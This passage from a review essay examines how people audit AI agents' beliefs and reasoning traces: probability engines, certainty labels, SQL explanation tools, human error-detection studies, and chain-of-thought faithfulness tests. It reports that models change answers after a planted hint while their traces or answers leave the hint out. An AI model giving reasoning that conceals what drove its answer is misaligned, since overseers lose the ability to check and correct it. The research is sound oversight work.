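b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s).

Then it corrects the prediction using the observation o. With Z(o | s′, a) for the chance of observing o if s′ is the true state, Bayes' rule gives

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) · b̄(s′) / Σₛ″ Z(o | s″, a) · b̄(s″).

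One of their tests is a standard puzzle with two doors. A tiger is behind one and treasure behind the other. Finding the treasure earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door costs 100. The player can also listen, which costs 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing. Starting from even odds, one sound from the left gives

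(0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85,

and a second sound from the left gives

(0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97.

If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door earns 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100 points on average. Listening again loses 1 point, so opening the door is the better immediate choice only when p is above 0.9.

| Sounds heard | Probability of tiger on the left | Average points from opening the right door | Better move |
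|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 | Listen |
| Left | 0.85 | −6.5 | Listen |
| Left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 | Open the right door |
| Left, right | 0.50 | −45 | Listen |

"The tiger is probably on the left" is a fair summary after one sound and after two, but opening the other door is a mistake after one sound and correct after two. An auditor who has only that sentence can't tell which case applies. The sentence also leaves out the probability needed to calculate the next update. A more precise sentence, such as "There is a 97% chance that the tiger is on the left", loses nothing in a puzzle with two doors, but with 64 possible states, a table is much easier to read.

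Numbers also lose information about the evidence behind them. A probability of 0.85 can come from one sound on the left, or from two on the left and one on the right. If an auditor suspects that the hearing is faulty or one sound was an echo, she needs the list of sounds. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, argue for structured records that keep the evidence and its source with each belief. They worry, among other things, that a group of agents can repeat a claim so that it seems to have independent support. In the tiger puzzle, counting one sound twice would raise the probability from 0.85 to 0.97, enough to make opening a door seem justified when it isn't.

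### Did the probabilities beat prose?

Chattopadhayay and Halder compared their engine with a version in which the language model kept its own written summary of its beliefs, and with one that saw only the latest observation. All three used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The agent found the treasure in 38 of 40 games with the engine, and in 32 with each of the other two versions. Those two always opened a door on the first turn, while the version with the engine listened 1.45 times on average before opening one.

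This result is weak evidence that numbers work better than words, because the written summary was also supposed to contain probabilities, given as percentages. The two versions differed in whether a program or the language model did the calculation. The program also had the 85% accuracy of the hearing built in, while the prompts that the paper reproduces for the other two versions don't mention it. When Chattopadhayay and Halder ran the engine again for a different part of the study, with the same prompt and settings, it succeeded in only 21 of 25 games (84%), compared with 80% for the written summary.

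In the other test, an agent looked for weak points in a network of six computers. Its average return was 7.9 with the written summary and −2.8 with the engine, though with 40 runs each the difference could easily be noise. The written summary also had the better Brier score (0.78 against 0.91), which measures how far probabilities are from the truth, so lower is better. Each agent chose its own scans, so that score partly reflects how much evidence each one collected. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which reports better returns and better calibrated beliefs for the engine in both tests. The agent using the engine was slightly more consistent, in that its choices varied less between histories that should lead to the same beliefs.

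No human auditor took part, so the argument that the engine helps with debugging depends on its design. The log records the full set of probabilities before and after every observation, and anyone can check the calculations. It also flags any event that should be impossible under the program's model of the world, so the operator can see that the model is wrong.

Smaller mistakes trigger no warning. An earlier version of Chattopadhayay and Halder's algorithm left out the prediction step, and its output would still have been a set of probabilities adding up to 1. Playing the tiger game wouldn't have exposed the mistake either, because listening doesn't move the tiger. When they removed the step on purpose, the agent succeeded in 23 of 25 games, slightly more than with the step. In a puzzle where the tiger could change rooms, the same omission would make the probabilities wrong.

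The engine also cannot assign any probability to a state that nobody listed. If the house had an unlisted third door, the engine could not detect it, however long it listened. A model writing freely might at least write that a sound seemed to come from neither side.

### Short claims with a certainty label

Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-BRACE*, combine the two approaches. One model maintains a list of short claims in English, each with one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. Another model chooses the next action from the goal, the list and the latest observation. For the kettle, such a list might contain these two entries:

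- The kettle arrived on 3 March: *confirmed*.
- The 30 days run from the order date: *possible*.

This format seems good for the clerk because she can use the labels to find the weak point, which is that the agent refused a refund based on something only "possible". It would help her only if the labels are accurate and the agent actually acts on the list.

Singh and colleagues tested the design on text adventure games, in which an agent explores rooms and handles objects. The table gives the average success rate for two small models.

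| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Only two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Seven labels, without joint training of the list-writing model | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| Plain summary, also without joint training | 39.4% | 45.3% |

The full design beats the plain summary by about 34 points. Some of this gap may come from joint training, which the list-writing model received and the summarizing model did not, although Singh and colleagues attribute such gaps to the labels. The summary is only 11 or 12 points behind the version without joint training, and it still differs from that version both in having no labels and in running its facts together. The cleanest test of the labels is cutting them from seven to two, which lowers the score by 4.5 points for one model and 14 for the other. Graded uncertainty therefore seems to help these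 agents, but how much varies a lot between models.

It is less clear that readers could take the labels at face value. To score them, Singh and colleagues converted each label into a probability, such as 1 for "confirmed" and 0.75 for "probable", and had another language model judge which claims were true. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved from 0.40 to 0.28 during a game. They describe this as better than chance, which they put at 0.25, but it is worse than the 0.25 an agent would score by giving every claim a 50% probability.

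Converting "unknown" into a probability of 0 may have caused part of the trouble, because it treats not knowing whether a door is locked as certainty that it isn't. In a refund case, if it is unknown whether the parcel arrived, someone should look for the delivery record, whereas knowing that it did not arrive could settle the case. Words express this difference more easily than a single scale from 0 to 1.

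The list is also limited by design. Developers specify the topics it must cover, such as the agent's location and what it is carrying, and they exclude plans and intentions. An auditor could learn the agent's beliefs from the list but would need another source for its plans.

### People checking database queries

Database queries are useful for comparing sentences with code, because a query and its explanation can carry nearly the same information. *SQLucid* (2024) describes a tool for querying databases in English. A model writes a query in SQL, the standard database language, and the tool displays it as numbered English steps.

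In the paper's example, a social scientist called Alice asks about flights in the first quarter of 2022. One step reads "Keep the records where month is January." Alice has never learned SQL, but she can see that the step covers only one month of the quarter and that no step mentions the year. She changes the step to cover January to March and adds a step for 2022. The tool then rewrites the query to match, so her edit repairs the actual computation. The model that turns edited steps back into SQL produces an exact match about nine times in ten.

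In the main experiment, 30 people each used SQLucid and two other tools, with eight questions and ten minutes for each tool. One alternative asked multiple-choice questions to clear up ambiguities, and the other let people use menus to correct the links between phrases and parts of the query. All three used the same model to write the first query, which was right about half the time. Among the answers that people finished, 85% were correct with SQLucid, 67% with the menus and 56% with the multiple-choice questions. The half of the participants who had never used SQL got 5.4 questions right on average with SQLucid, close to the experts' 5.9.

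This is the best support so far for the idea that knowing the subject is enough. But the experiment didn't test the same tool with SQL in place of the English. SQLucid also highlighted the relevant columns of the database and could show the rows left after each step. For each question, participants checked the highlights about ten times and the intermediate rows three or four times, and the paper attributes much of the result to these features. The result therefore favours English combined with a view of the data over two rather different interfaces, but it doesn't show how much the English contributed.

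The participants were also overconfident. Their average confidence in SQLucid's queries was 6.4 out of 7, although 15% of their finished answers were wrong. Seven of them asked for a confidence score on each step so they would know which steps to check, which is close to what Agent-BRACE's labels are meant to provide.

Other aids have helped less. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) had 26 people try several existing ways to find and fix mistakes in generated queries, and these methods had clear limitations on complex questions. The paper also sorted the mistakes into 48 types, which suggests that writing an automatic check for each would be hard.

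A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same faulty query, half of them in SQL and half in English, with no other help. The same design could test the profiles that recommendation services keep of their users. One group would see "likes slow crime dramas, dislikes gore", the other would see a numbered slider for each genre, and both would try to correct a planted mistake. A reasonable guess is that people would do better with sliders when they need to show *how much* they dislike gore, and with words when the mistake concerns a taste that has no slider. Experiments that show readers a model's reasoning in several formats come closer to this design than the SQLucid study does.

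### When software can check every step

Formal proof is the strongest case for structure, because a program can find a faulty step in a formal proof and no comparable check exists for prose. The program, called a proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so nobody has to read the steps or trust the person or model that wrote them.

What remains is to decide whether the statement proved is the one people intended. An illustration in Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, shows how easily the two come apart. The example is a rule for a self-driving car:

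(green ∧ clear) ⇒ forward

Bortolotti and colleagues explain the formula (green ∧ clear) ⇒ forward as meaning that the car can move forward when the light is green and the road is clear. But the formula rules out only one of the eight possible situations, in which the light is green, the road is clear and the car stays put. It therefore allows the car to drive through a red light. If the intended rule is that the car may move *only* when the light is green and the road is clear, the formula should be forward ⇒ (green ∧ clear). This is a toy example, but a checker could verify a thousand steps of reasoning from the first formula without finding anything wrong.

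The paper calls a formula permissive if its only error is allowing things it shouldn't, strict if its only error is forbidding things it should allow, and incomparable if it makes both errors. On the second reading, the driving rule is incomparable because it allows three dangerous situations and forbids a harmless one. The refund agent's rule is strict. Orders come before deliveries, so counting from the order date never grants a refund that the policy forbids, but it refuses some that the policy allows.

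Bortolotti and colleagues measured these errors by counting the situations in which formulas written by language models disagreed with reference formulas. They found that the models' formulas were often similar to those of human experts, and that success depended on how detailed the written description was. But the method needs a correct formula for comparison, and the point of having a model write the formula is to help people who have no expert to write it.

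People who can't read logic could instead check what a rule allows in particular situations. They will object immediately if it allows a car to move forward when the light is red and the road is blocked. This works well with three yes-or-no facts, which give only eight situations. With 20 facts there are more than a million, so somebody has to choose which ones to show.

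## Whether people find more errors when they can read the reasoning

People find most of the errors that researchers plant in a model's school arithmetic, but people who judge a model's answers to hard physics and mathematics problems do only slightly better than chance, even when they can read the full reasoning. Three factors explain most of the difference between such results: whether readers can check a step themselves, whether the error is visible in the text, and whether they already agree with the answer.

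### Readers who can check the steps

Lim and colleagues recruited 50 people from university courses to read solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5 to problems in arithmetic, logic and fact-finding. The model solved 140 problems in six formats each, and the researchers kept the 27 it answered correctly in every format. They planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the solutions. Each reader saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, and had to identify the faulty step or say there was none. All six formats were prose, so the experiment tested the effect of adding structure to sentences and provides little evidence about replacing them with numbers.

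| Format | Noticed the error | Named the right step | False alarms | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Majority answer of five attempts | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Sub-questions in order | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
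| General template, then solution | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

Readers noticed the error 92% to 96% of the time in every format, even when the model hadn't been asked to reason step by step. Readers who chose "I cannot determine" also counted as noticing. They could probably have solved most of these problems themselves, so they didn't need to see much of the model's reasoning to suspect a mistake. The format made more difference to whether they could locate the error. Among readers who named a step, 95.5% named the right one with plain steps, compared with 57.1% when a plan came before the solution. One possible reason is that a quantity mentioned in the plan appears again in the solution, so readers could place the error in either, but the study didn't test this.

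The researchers planted errors in only six plan-first solutions, so one or two confusing cases could account for much of the gap in locating errors, though the gap looks too large to be chance if every reading is independent. The difference in false alarms, 7.7% against 19.2%, comes from two readings against five and could easily be luck. Lim and colleagues report no significance tests for either difference.

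In every format, readers had more trouble identifying the type of error than locating it. They found the right step in 109 readings, but also chose the right type of error in only 43 of those. No reader of plan-first text did both. Readers also often disagreed about which step in a solution mattered most.

Lim and colleagues emphasize a mismatch between the formats people prefer and the formats that help them. Plan-first text fits this pattern because it got the most votes but had poor results, although it led plain steps by only 13 votes to 11. Readers judged the formats rather well on more specific questions. Plain steps got the most votes for making errors easy to detect, and sub-questions got the most for making them easy to locate. Readers who used sub-questions named the right step 19 times out of 21.

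In a separate task without planted errors, people rated how far they would rely on each solution. Plain steps averaged 4.0 out of 5 and answer-first text 3.3, and readers were less inclined to verify the plain steps before using them. The solutions were sound, so this trust wasn't misplaced, but a format that makes checking easier may also make people feel less need to check.

### Sentences, code and graphs

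In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) came closer than the database studies to giving people the same content in English and in code with the same aids. They presented solutions to school word problems in four formats and randomly assigned each of 125 undergraduates to one. The baseline was ordinary step-by-step text. An interactive version kept the sentences but showed them one step at a time, next to the question and a summary of the known quantities, with each quantity in its own colour. The other two versions had similar aids but presented the reasoning as lines of code-like text or as a graph with quantities as nodes and operations as links.

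Each student judged ten solutions. Nine contained a planted error, such as a slip in arithmetic, a wrong unit or a missing step.

| Display | Judged correctly | Named the faulty step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

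All three interactive displays did significantly better than ordinary text, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant. The colours, summary and paging controls therefore seem to have mattered more than the choice between sentences and symbols. This counts against the strong view that plain-language sentences have a clear advantage. It doesn't favour wordless formats either, since the code had comments and the graph had text underneath. The readers were undergraduates who had all taken mathematics beyond high school, and a refund clerk might find code-like lines much harder.

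The scores for judging solutions should be read with some caution, because a student who clicked "incorrect" all ten times would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. The figures for naming the faulty step are better evidence, because guessing rarely produces the right step. Zhou and colleagues also print the same overall test statistic for judgments, locations and times, which is very unlikely to be correct for all three. Their case therefore depends on the separate comparisons between pairs of displays, which showed no significant difference in speed.

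Structure hurt readers in one experiment and helped in the other, but the two experiments used different kinds of structure. A plan adds text that the reader has to match with the solution. Zhou and colleagues' displays laid out the existing steps and put the facts needed to check them alongside. In the kettle example, a similar display would show the clerk "ordered 20 February, delivered 3 March" beside the agent's count of 36 days, so she could see which date the agent used without opening another record.

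### What false alarms cost

Each of Zhou and colleagues' students saw only one sound solution, so we can learn little about false alarms from the experiment. False alarms can make a check not worth having. Suppose clerks at the shop read 1,000 refund decisions, 50 of them wrong, and do as well as Lim and colleagues' readers did with plain steps. They would flag about 46 of the wrong decisions and 73 of the right ones, so roughly two flags in five would be justified. With plan-first text, at those readers' rates, they would flag 48 wrong decisions and 183 right ones, and only one flag in five would be justified.

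The comparison between the two formats is shaky because it depends on so few readings. But the arithmetic is a problem for any format when errors are rare. The clerks would also have to read all 1,000 decisions as attentively as volunteers who know they are looking for errors, which seems unlikely.

Software could reduce how much people have to read by flagging suspicious sentences. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReasonDiag, a tool that splits a reasoning trace into sentences and identifies the earlier claims each one depends on. It looks up factual claims on the web and translates logical steps into formulas for a solver. It flags a factual claim if the sources conflict or if it finds none, and a logical step if it relies on an unstated assumption.

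Chen and colleagues tested the flags on 13 traces in which human annotators had labelled 1,171 checkable sentences. On average, the tool caught 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simple prompt caught 66%, and 43% of its flags were correct. Chen and colleagues prefer to catch more errors because, they argue, a false flag takes only a short check, while a missed error sends the user back to search the whole trace. That is sensible for readers who can dismiss a false flag quickly, but those who can't judge the step will have to rely on flags that are mostly wrong.

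### Traces that are too long to follow

The solutions in the two student experiments had about four to seven steps. Reasoning models can write a hundred or more steps for one question, and a person who can check any one step may not be able to check them all. Before building ReasonDiag, Chen and colleagues had nine experienced users examine a faulty trace of this kind, then surveyed them about what makes such traces hard to inspect.

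Respondents complained that the trace was too long and repetitive and had no summary. Several couldn't connect conclusions to their premises because the model had revised earlier claims. To check facts, they had to leave the trace and search the web. They also started in different places. One began with the model's plan, another with key assumptions and results, and a third with passages where the model repeated itself. These answers suggest that knowing where to start is a separate skill, even though advocates of plain language are right that a person can begin examining a sentence without training.

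A long trace can still contain useful clues. In one of Chen and colleagues' case studies, a doctoral student examined an answer about the 1977 baseball season. The model first recalled some statistics with phrases such as "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the figures as settled facts, although the model had found no new evidence. The student could follow this change because the trace included the hedging phrases. A table of the figures would have hidden the change unless it also had a field for certainty.

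By following ReasonDiag's links between claims, an undergraduate traced a wrong answer back through 97 steps to a subtraction in which the model wrote that it had to borrow from the thousands digit but didn't reduce that digit. Sixteen people tried the tool and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, and interviews showed that they liked it. But Chen and colleagues had no comparison group reading the plain trace, so their study doesn't show whether people found more errors with the tool.

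### Problems the reader cannot solve

Auditors often have to judge work they could not do themselves. To recreate this situation, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problem.

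Each person saw eight problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Four answers were right and four wrong. People earned 25 cents for each answer that they correctly judged right or wrong. Palod and colleagues randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which saw:

- the answer alone
- the answer with the model's raw reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace
- the answer with an argument that it was correct
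- the answer with arguments for and against it

A different model wrote the arguments afterwards, from the question and the answer, without seeing the trace.

The paper's main table gives recall, the share of right answers that people accepted, and precision, the share of accepted answers that were right. An auditor is more interested in how often people accepted wrong answers. Because right and wrong answers were equally common, this share follows from the other two. If r is recall, p is precision and w is the share of wrong answers accepted, then

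p = r / (r + w), so w = r · (1 − p) / p.

For the answer alone, this gives 0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533 ≈ 0.53. For the trace it gives 0.760 × 0.421 / 0.579 ≈ 0.55, and for the arguments on both sides 0.677 × 0.409 / 0.591 ≈ 0.47. A second table in the paper has the direct counts, which differ slightly, apparently because the first leaves out one person in most groups. On those counts, the trace and the answer alone come out level:

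| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who read the trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, as they would if the trace were informative. This doesn't support the study's conclusion that traces, like one-sided arguments, are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. Palod and colleagues also claim that traces significantly increased false trust, defined as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but their own table shows this share falling from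 47.3% with the answer alone to 41.9% with the trace.

The significance tests also don't settle the question, because they compare each group only with the group that saw arguments on both sides, and never compare the trace with the answer alone. In the published counts, people who read the trace accepted 75 of 100 right answers, compared with 58 of 96 for people who saw only the answer. If the judgments were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about three times in a hundred, but they weren't fully independent because each person made several. The fairest reading is that the trace may have helped people recognize right answers but did not help them reject wrong ones.

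That is still a disappointing result for debugging, because people who could read the full reasoning and had money at stake accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

Results with the trace also varied with what readers said they already knew. Among those who said they could not solve a problem, 46.7% of judgments were correct with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy fell from 80.0% with the answer alone to 63.6% with the trace. These subgroups are small and self-selected, so the trace may not have caused the drop. It is plausible, though, that people sometimes abandon a correct objection after reading a long, confidently worded derivation.

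Participants' sense that an explanation had helped them was a poor guide to whether they judged the answer correctly. After each problem, those who had seen an explanation reported whether it helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they did not, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Participants found the one-sided argument helpful most often, in 83% of cases. Its author had never seen how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer, so participants were rating how plausible the argument was.

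### Arguing both sides

People who read arguments both for and against an answer accepted wrong answers least often, 46.9% of the time. The study's best-supported finding is that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 1.7 times as high when people read only the argument in favour. The evidence that showing both sides works better than showing no argument is weaker. Correct judgments overall were seven points higher with both sides, a significant gain in one statistical model, but a simpler method gives an interval of −2.6 to +17 points. On wrong answers alone, the difference between these two groups is not significant.

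An argument against an answer doesn't have to identify a real error. DeepSeek-R1 solved one integral correctly, but the arguments against its answer listed mistakes that somebody might make, such as misusing a symmetry or getting a sign wrong, without showing that the model had made any of them. Such a list mainly reminds readers that the answer could be wrong. It will make them doubt right answers too, and people who read arguments for and against an answer accepted fewer right answers than people who read the trace.

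Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common errors are. Showing people arguments for both sides instead of the trace led them to accept about seven fewer of every 100 wrong answers and reject about seven more of every 100 right ones. Of the shop's 1,000 decisions, 50 are wrong, so readers would accept about four fewer bad decisions and reject about 69 more good ones. For the trade to be worthwhile, accepting a bad decision would have to cost the shop nearly 20 times as much as rejecting a good one. This estimate is only a rough guide because the differences behind it are not statistically significant and people may read differently when they expect few errors.

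More specific reasons to doubt an answer might help readers more. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. Links to sources and visible inconsistencies in the explanation reduced their reliance on wrong answers. Both give readers something they can check without knowing the answer.

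### Errors that leave a gap

Omissions are harder to spot than false statements. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *Critical or Compliant?*. They showed each of 800 online workers one picture of a social situation, with a short description, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest contained a planted omission, contradiction or invented detail. Participants first answered whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

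Readers reported an error in 69% of the texts with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with an omission. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the texts with sound reasoning. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state, so not every miss was necessarily careless. The lower rate for omissions still supports using required fields, which make missing steps visible.

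Omissions were also the hardest errors to find for six models that examined the same material. When asked a general question about errors, a model found 31% of the omissions. When given a list of the kinds of error to look for, it found 79% and raised no more false alarms. A prompt aimed at missing steps increased this to 90%, but the model also flagged half of the sound texts. A checklist, such as a form with required fields, might help human readers in the same way, but Park and colleagues didn't try one with people.

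Each text was written in one of three tones, with hedging words such as "perhaps", neutral wording or confident phrases such as "without doubt". Readers reported an error in 50% of the hedged texts, 47% of the neutral ones and 41% of the confident ones, though their trust in the system hardly changed. These averages appear to include texts without errors, so confident wording may have made people less willing to report any error, real or not. Either way, an auditor has reason to worry about a summary that removes a model's hedging.

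### When the answer already seems right

Park and colleagues prepared each scenario with two verdicts, one that matched the judgment in an existing collection of labelled moral scenarios and one that contradicted it. Each participant saw only one. The verdict had a large effect on whether people reported an error in the *reasoning*:

| Planted error | Reported an error, verdict matches | Reported an error, verdict contradicts |
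|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

When people disagreed with the verdict, they seem to have become readier to report errors but not much better at finding them. They also reported far more errors in reasoning that had none. Subtracting these false alarms gives a rough measure of how well readers told faulty reasoning from sound. For contradictions, the result is 51 points when readers agreed with the verdict and 55 when they disagreed. For invented details it is 47 and 51, and for omissions 27 and 21.

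Some of the extra complaints may have been fair. If reasoning reaches a morally wrong verdict without contradicting itself, skipping a step or inventing a detail, it probably starts from a bad moral premise, which a reader might reasonably call an error. Moral judgment is also an unusual test, because people have strong opinions about the verdict and can't look up the right one. With arithmetic, a reader can redo the sum and discover that she was wrong to agree.

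People who missed an error rated their trust in the system at 3.1 on a seven-point scale, about the same as people who had read sound reasoning (3.2). People who caught an error rated their trust at 2.0. Agreement and trust were closely correlated. Park and colleagues note that this doesn't show that agreement makes people inattentive, since people who notice an error have good reason to agree less afterwards.

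The shop is most at risk when the agent reaches an acceptable decision for a bad reason. A clerk who thinks the customer deserves a refund may go through the refusal line by line and find the wrong starting date. She is much less likely to examine a refund that the agent granted by misreading the policy in the customer's favour, or one where two mistakes cancelled out. Park and colleagues suggest checking more closely when the user and model disagree, which would catch the mistaken refusal but miss these cases. The shop could instead hide the decision until the clerk has judged the steps, or pick some decisions at random for a full check. None of these experiments tested either method.

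## Whether a reasoning trace shows what produced the answer

The experiments with human readers tested whether people can tell sound reasoning from faulty reasoning. An engineer who wants to repair the refund agent also needs to know whether the written reasoning affected the answer. If the agent refused the kettle refund because of an old complaint in the customer's file, correcting the date in its trace won't change the decision. Reading the trace can't show this, so researchers use counterfactual tests. They have found that the text of a trace often influences the answer. But traces also leave out things that changed the answer, and people are bad at guessing which sentences a model depended on.

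### Planting a hint

One common test puts a cause into the prompt and looks for it in the trace:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as "An expert thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to B.
4. Check whether the trace mentions the expert.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) credits the original hint test to Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that models could give biased answers without mentioning the source of the bias. If the answer changes after a hint is added and the trace doesn't mention the hint, the trace has probably left out a cause. Models generate words partly at random, so an answer sometimes changes without any hint. Testers therefore need many questions or repeated runs to judge whether the hint made the difference.

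A trace that mentions the hint proves less than one that omits it, since it may mention the expert only in passing and may still be inaccurate elsewhere. The test also covers only causes that someone thought to add. The shop could add "the manager would refuse this" to a customer's file and check whether the trace mentions the manager, but that wouldn't show whether old complaints affected the answer.

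*Lie to Me* (2026) counted mentions of the hint separately in the trace and in the answer that the user sees. Three models had a very large gap:

| Model | Trace mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

A reader would almost always learn about the hint from these models' full traces, but almost never from their answers alone. However, the study's overall figures depend on which automatic classifier is used. One labeled 69.7% of responses faithful and another labeled 82.6% faithful. The gap was largest, at 43 points, for hints that invite the model to agree with the user.

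A reasoning trace that doesn't mention a hint is harder to interpret when the hint rarely changes the answer. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, gave two small models descriptions of moral conflicts, with a hint that the person telling the story was in the wrong. The hint lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for a Gemma model and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a DeepSeek model. The researchers found mentions of the hint in 4 of 500 Gemma responses and 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses. In many of the other responses, the model may have reached the same verdict as it would have without the hint.

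But the suggestion also affected wording. In a story about a delayed flight, cancelling the suggestion's effect at one point in the text made Gemma more likely to write that the passenger felt "unfairly" treated and less likely to write "dismissed". Much of the influence ran through activations at the question and at spaces, line breaks and punctuation marks, where a reader would see nothing to object to.

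### Removing a sentence

Another 2023 study, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by Lanham and colleagues, shortened or reworded the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer without the second half of its trace, the answer didn't depend on that half. Du and colleagues describe the results as evidence that traces may be unfaithful, especially those of larger models. A larger model can more often solve the problem without writing anything, in which case cutting the text has little effect on its answer.

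Another test is to reword the trace without changing its meaning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, explain that if accuracy then drops, the exact words were carrying information that an ordinary reader would miss. They conclude that no single test catches every kind of unfaithful trace.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed single sentences and asked people to predict the effect. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 easy school problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. Let q be the question, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ the sentences so far, and M(·) the sentence the model writes next. Sentence sₜ depends on an earlier sentence sₖ if

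M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without sₖ),

where ≉ means "differs in meaning". The model always picked its likeliest token, so random choice couldn't cause a difference, and a second model judged whether the meaning had changed.

Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Each question marked a target sentence in a reasoning trace and four earlier sentences, and showed how the target would begin if it changed. People had to pick the one earlier sentence whose removal caused that change. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and the best person scored 48%. Neither spending longer on a question nor having a scientific background helped. On 25 of the questions, at least half the people agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. Accuracy was 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's. The Qwen3 figure is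 below chance, so something in the text was drawing readers to the wrong sentence.

### Is deletion a fair test?

In one of Levy and colleagues' problems, James runs three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week. The target sentence in the trace is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that influences it is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model begins a different one in place of the target, "So first, maybe I should find ...". A reader would naturally point instead to an earlier sentence that repeats the distance from the problem, but deleting it has no effect, presumably because the problem still gives the distance.

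Deletion therefore shows which sentence set the direction of the next one, but it can miss the source of a fact that appears twice. It can also count changes that hardly matter. In a problem about a dance class, deleting "Let me calculate 25% of 16" turns "16 divided by 4 is 4" into a sentence that begins "25% of 16 is 0.25", which looks like the same calculation by another method. When the model always picks the most likely token, even a tiny shift in the probabilities can produce a different sentence.

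Du and colleagues rerun the model from just before and just after a step instead of deleting it. But their measure gives a step that the solution logically requires a score of zero if a strong model can evaluate the logical expression correctly from any point in its trace.

The reader experiment is good evidence that people can't predict how removing a sentence will affect a model. It is weaker evidence against debugging from text. An engineer usually wants to know where a wrong number came from, but the models solved all 15 problems, so there were no wrong answers to explain.

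For that purpose, replacing a fact tends to work better than deleting it. Deleting "ordered on 20 February" from the refund agent's trace may change nothing, because the order file still contains the date. If the engineer instead changes the order date in the file to 1 March and leaves the delivery date alone, an agent that counts from the order date will find 27 days and grant the refund.

### The last line

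Once a trace is finished, the model may not need most of it to answer. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, gave models stored traces for questions that require facts from several paragraphs. With only the last line of the trace, two Qwen3 models scored within 2 points of their accuracy with the full trace. Removing only the last line lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points.

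This makes sense if the last line states the conclusion, and the earlier lines may still have produced that line. But it can mislead debugging, because an engineer who corrects an early step and leaves the old conclusion in place may see no change, even if the early step caused the error.

### Inserting text

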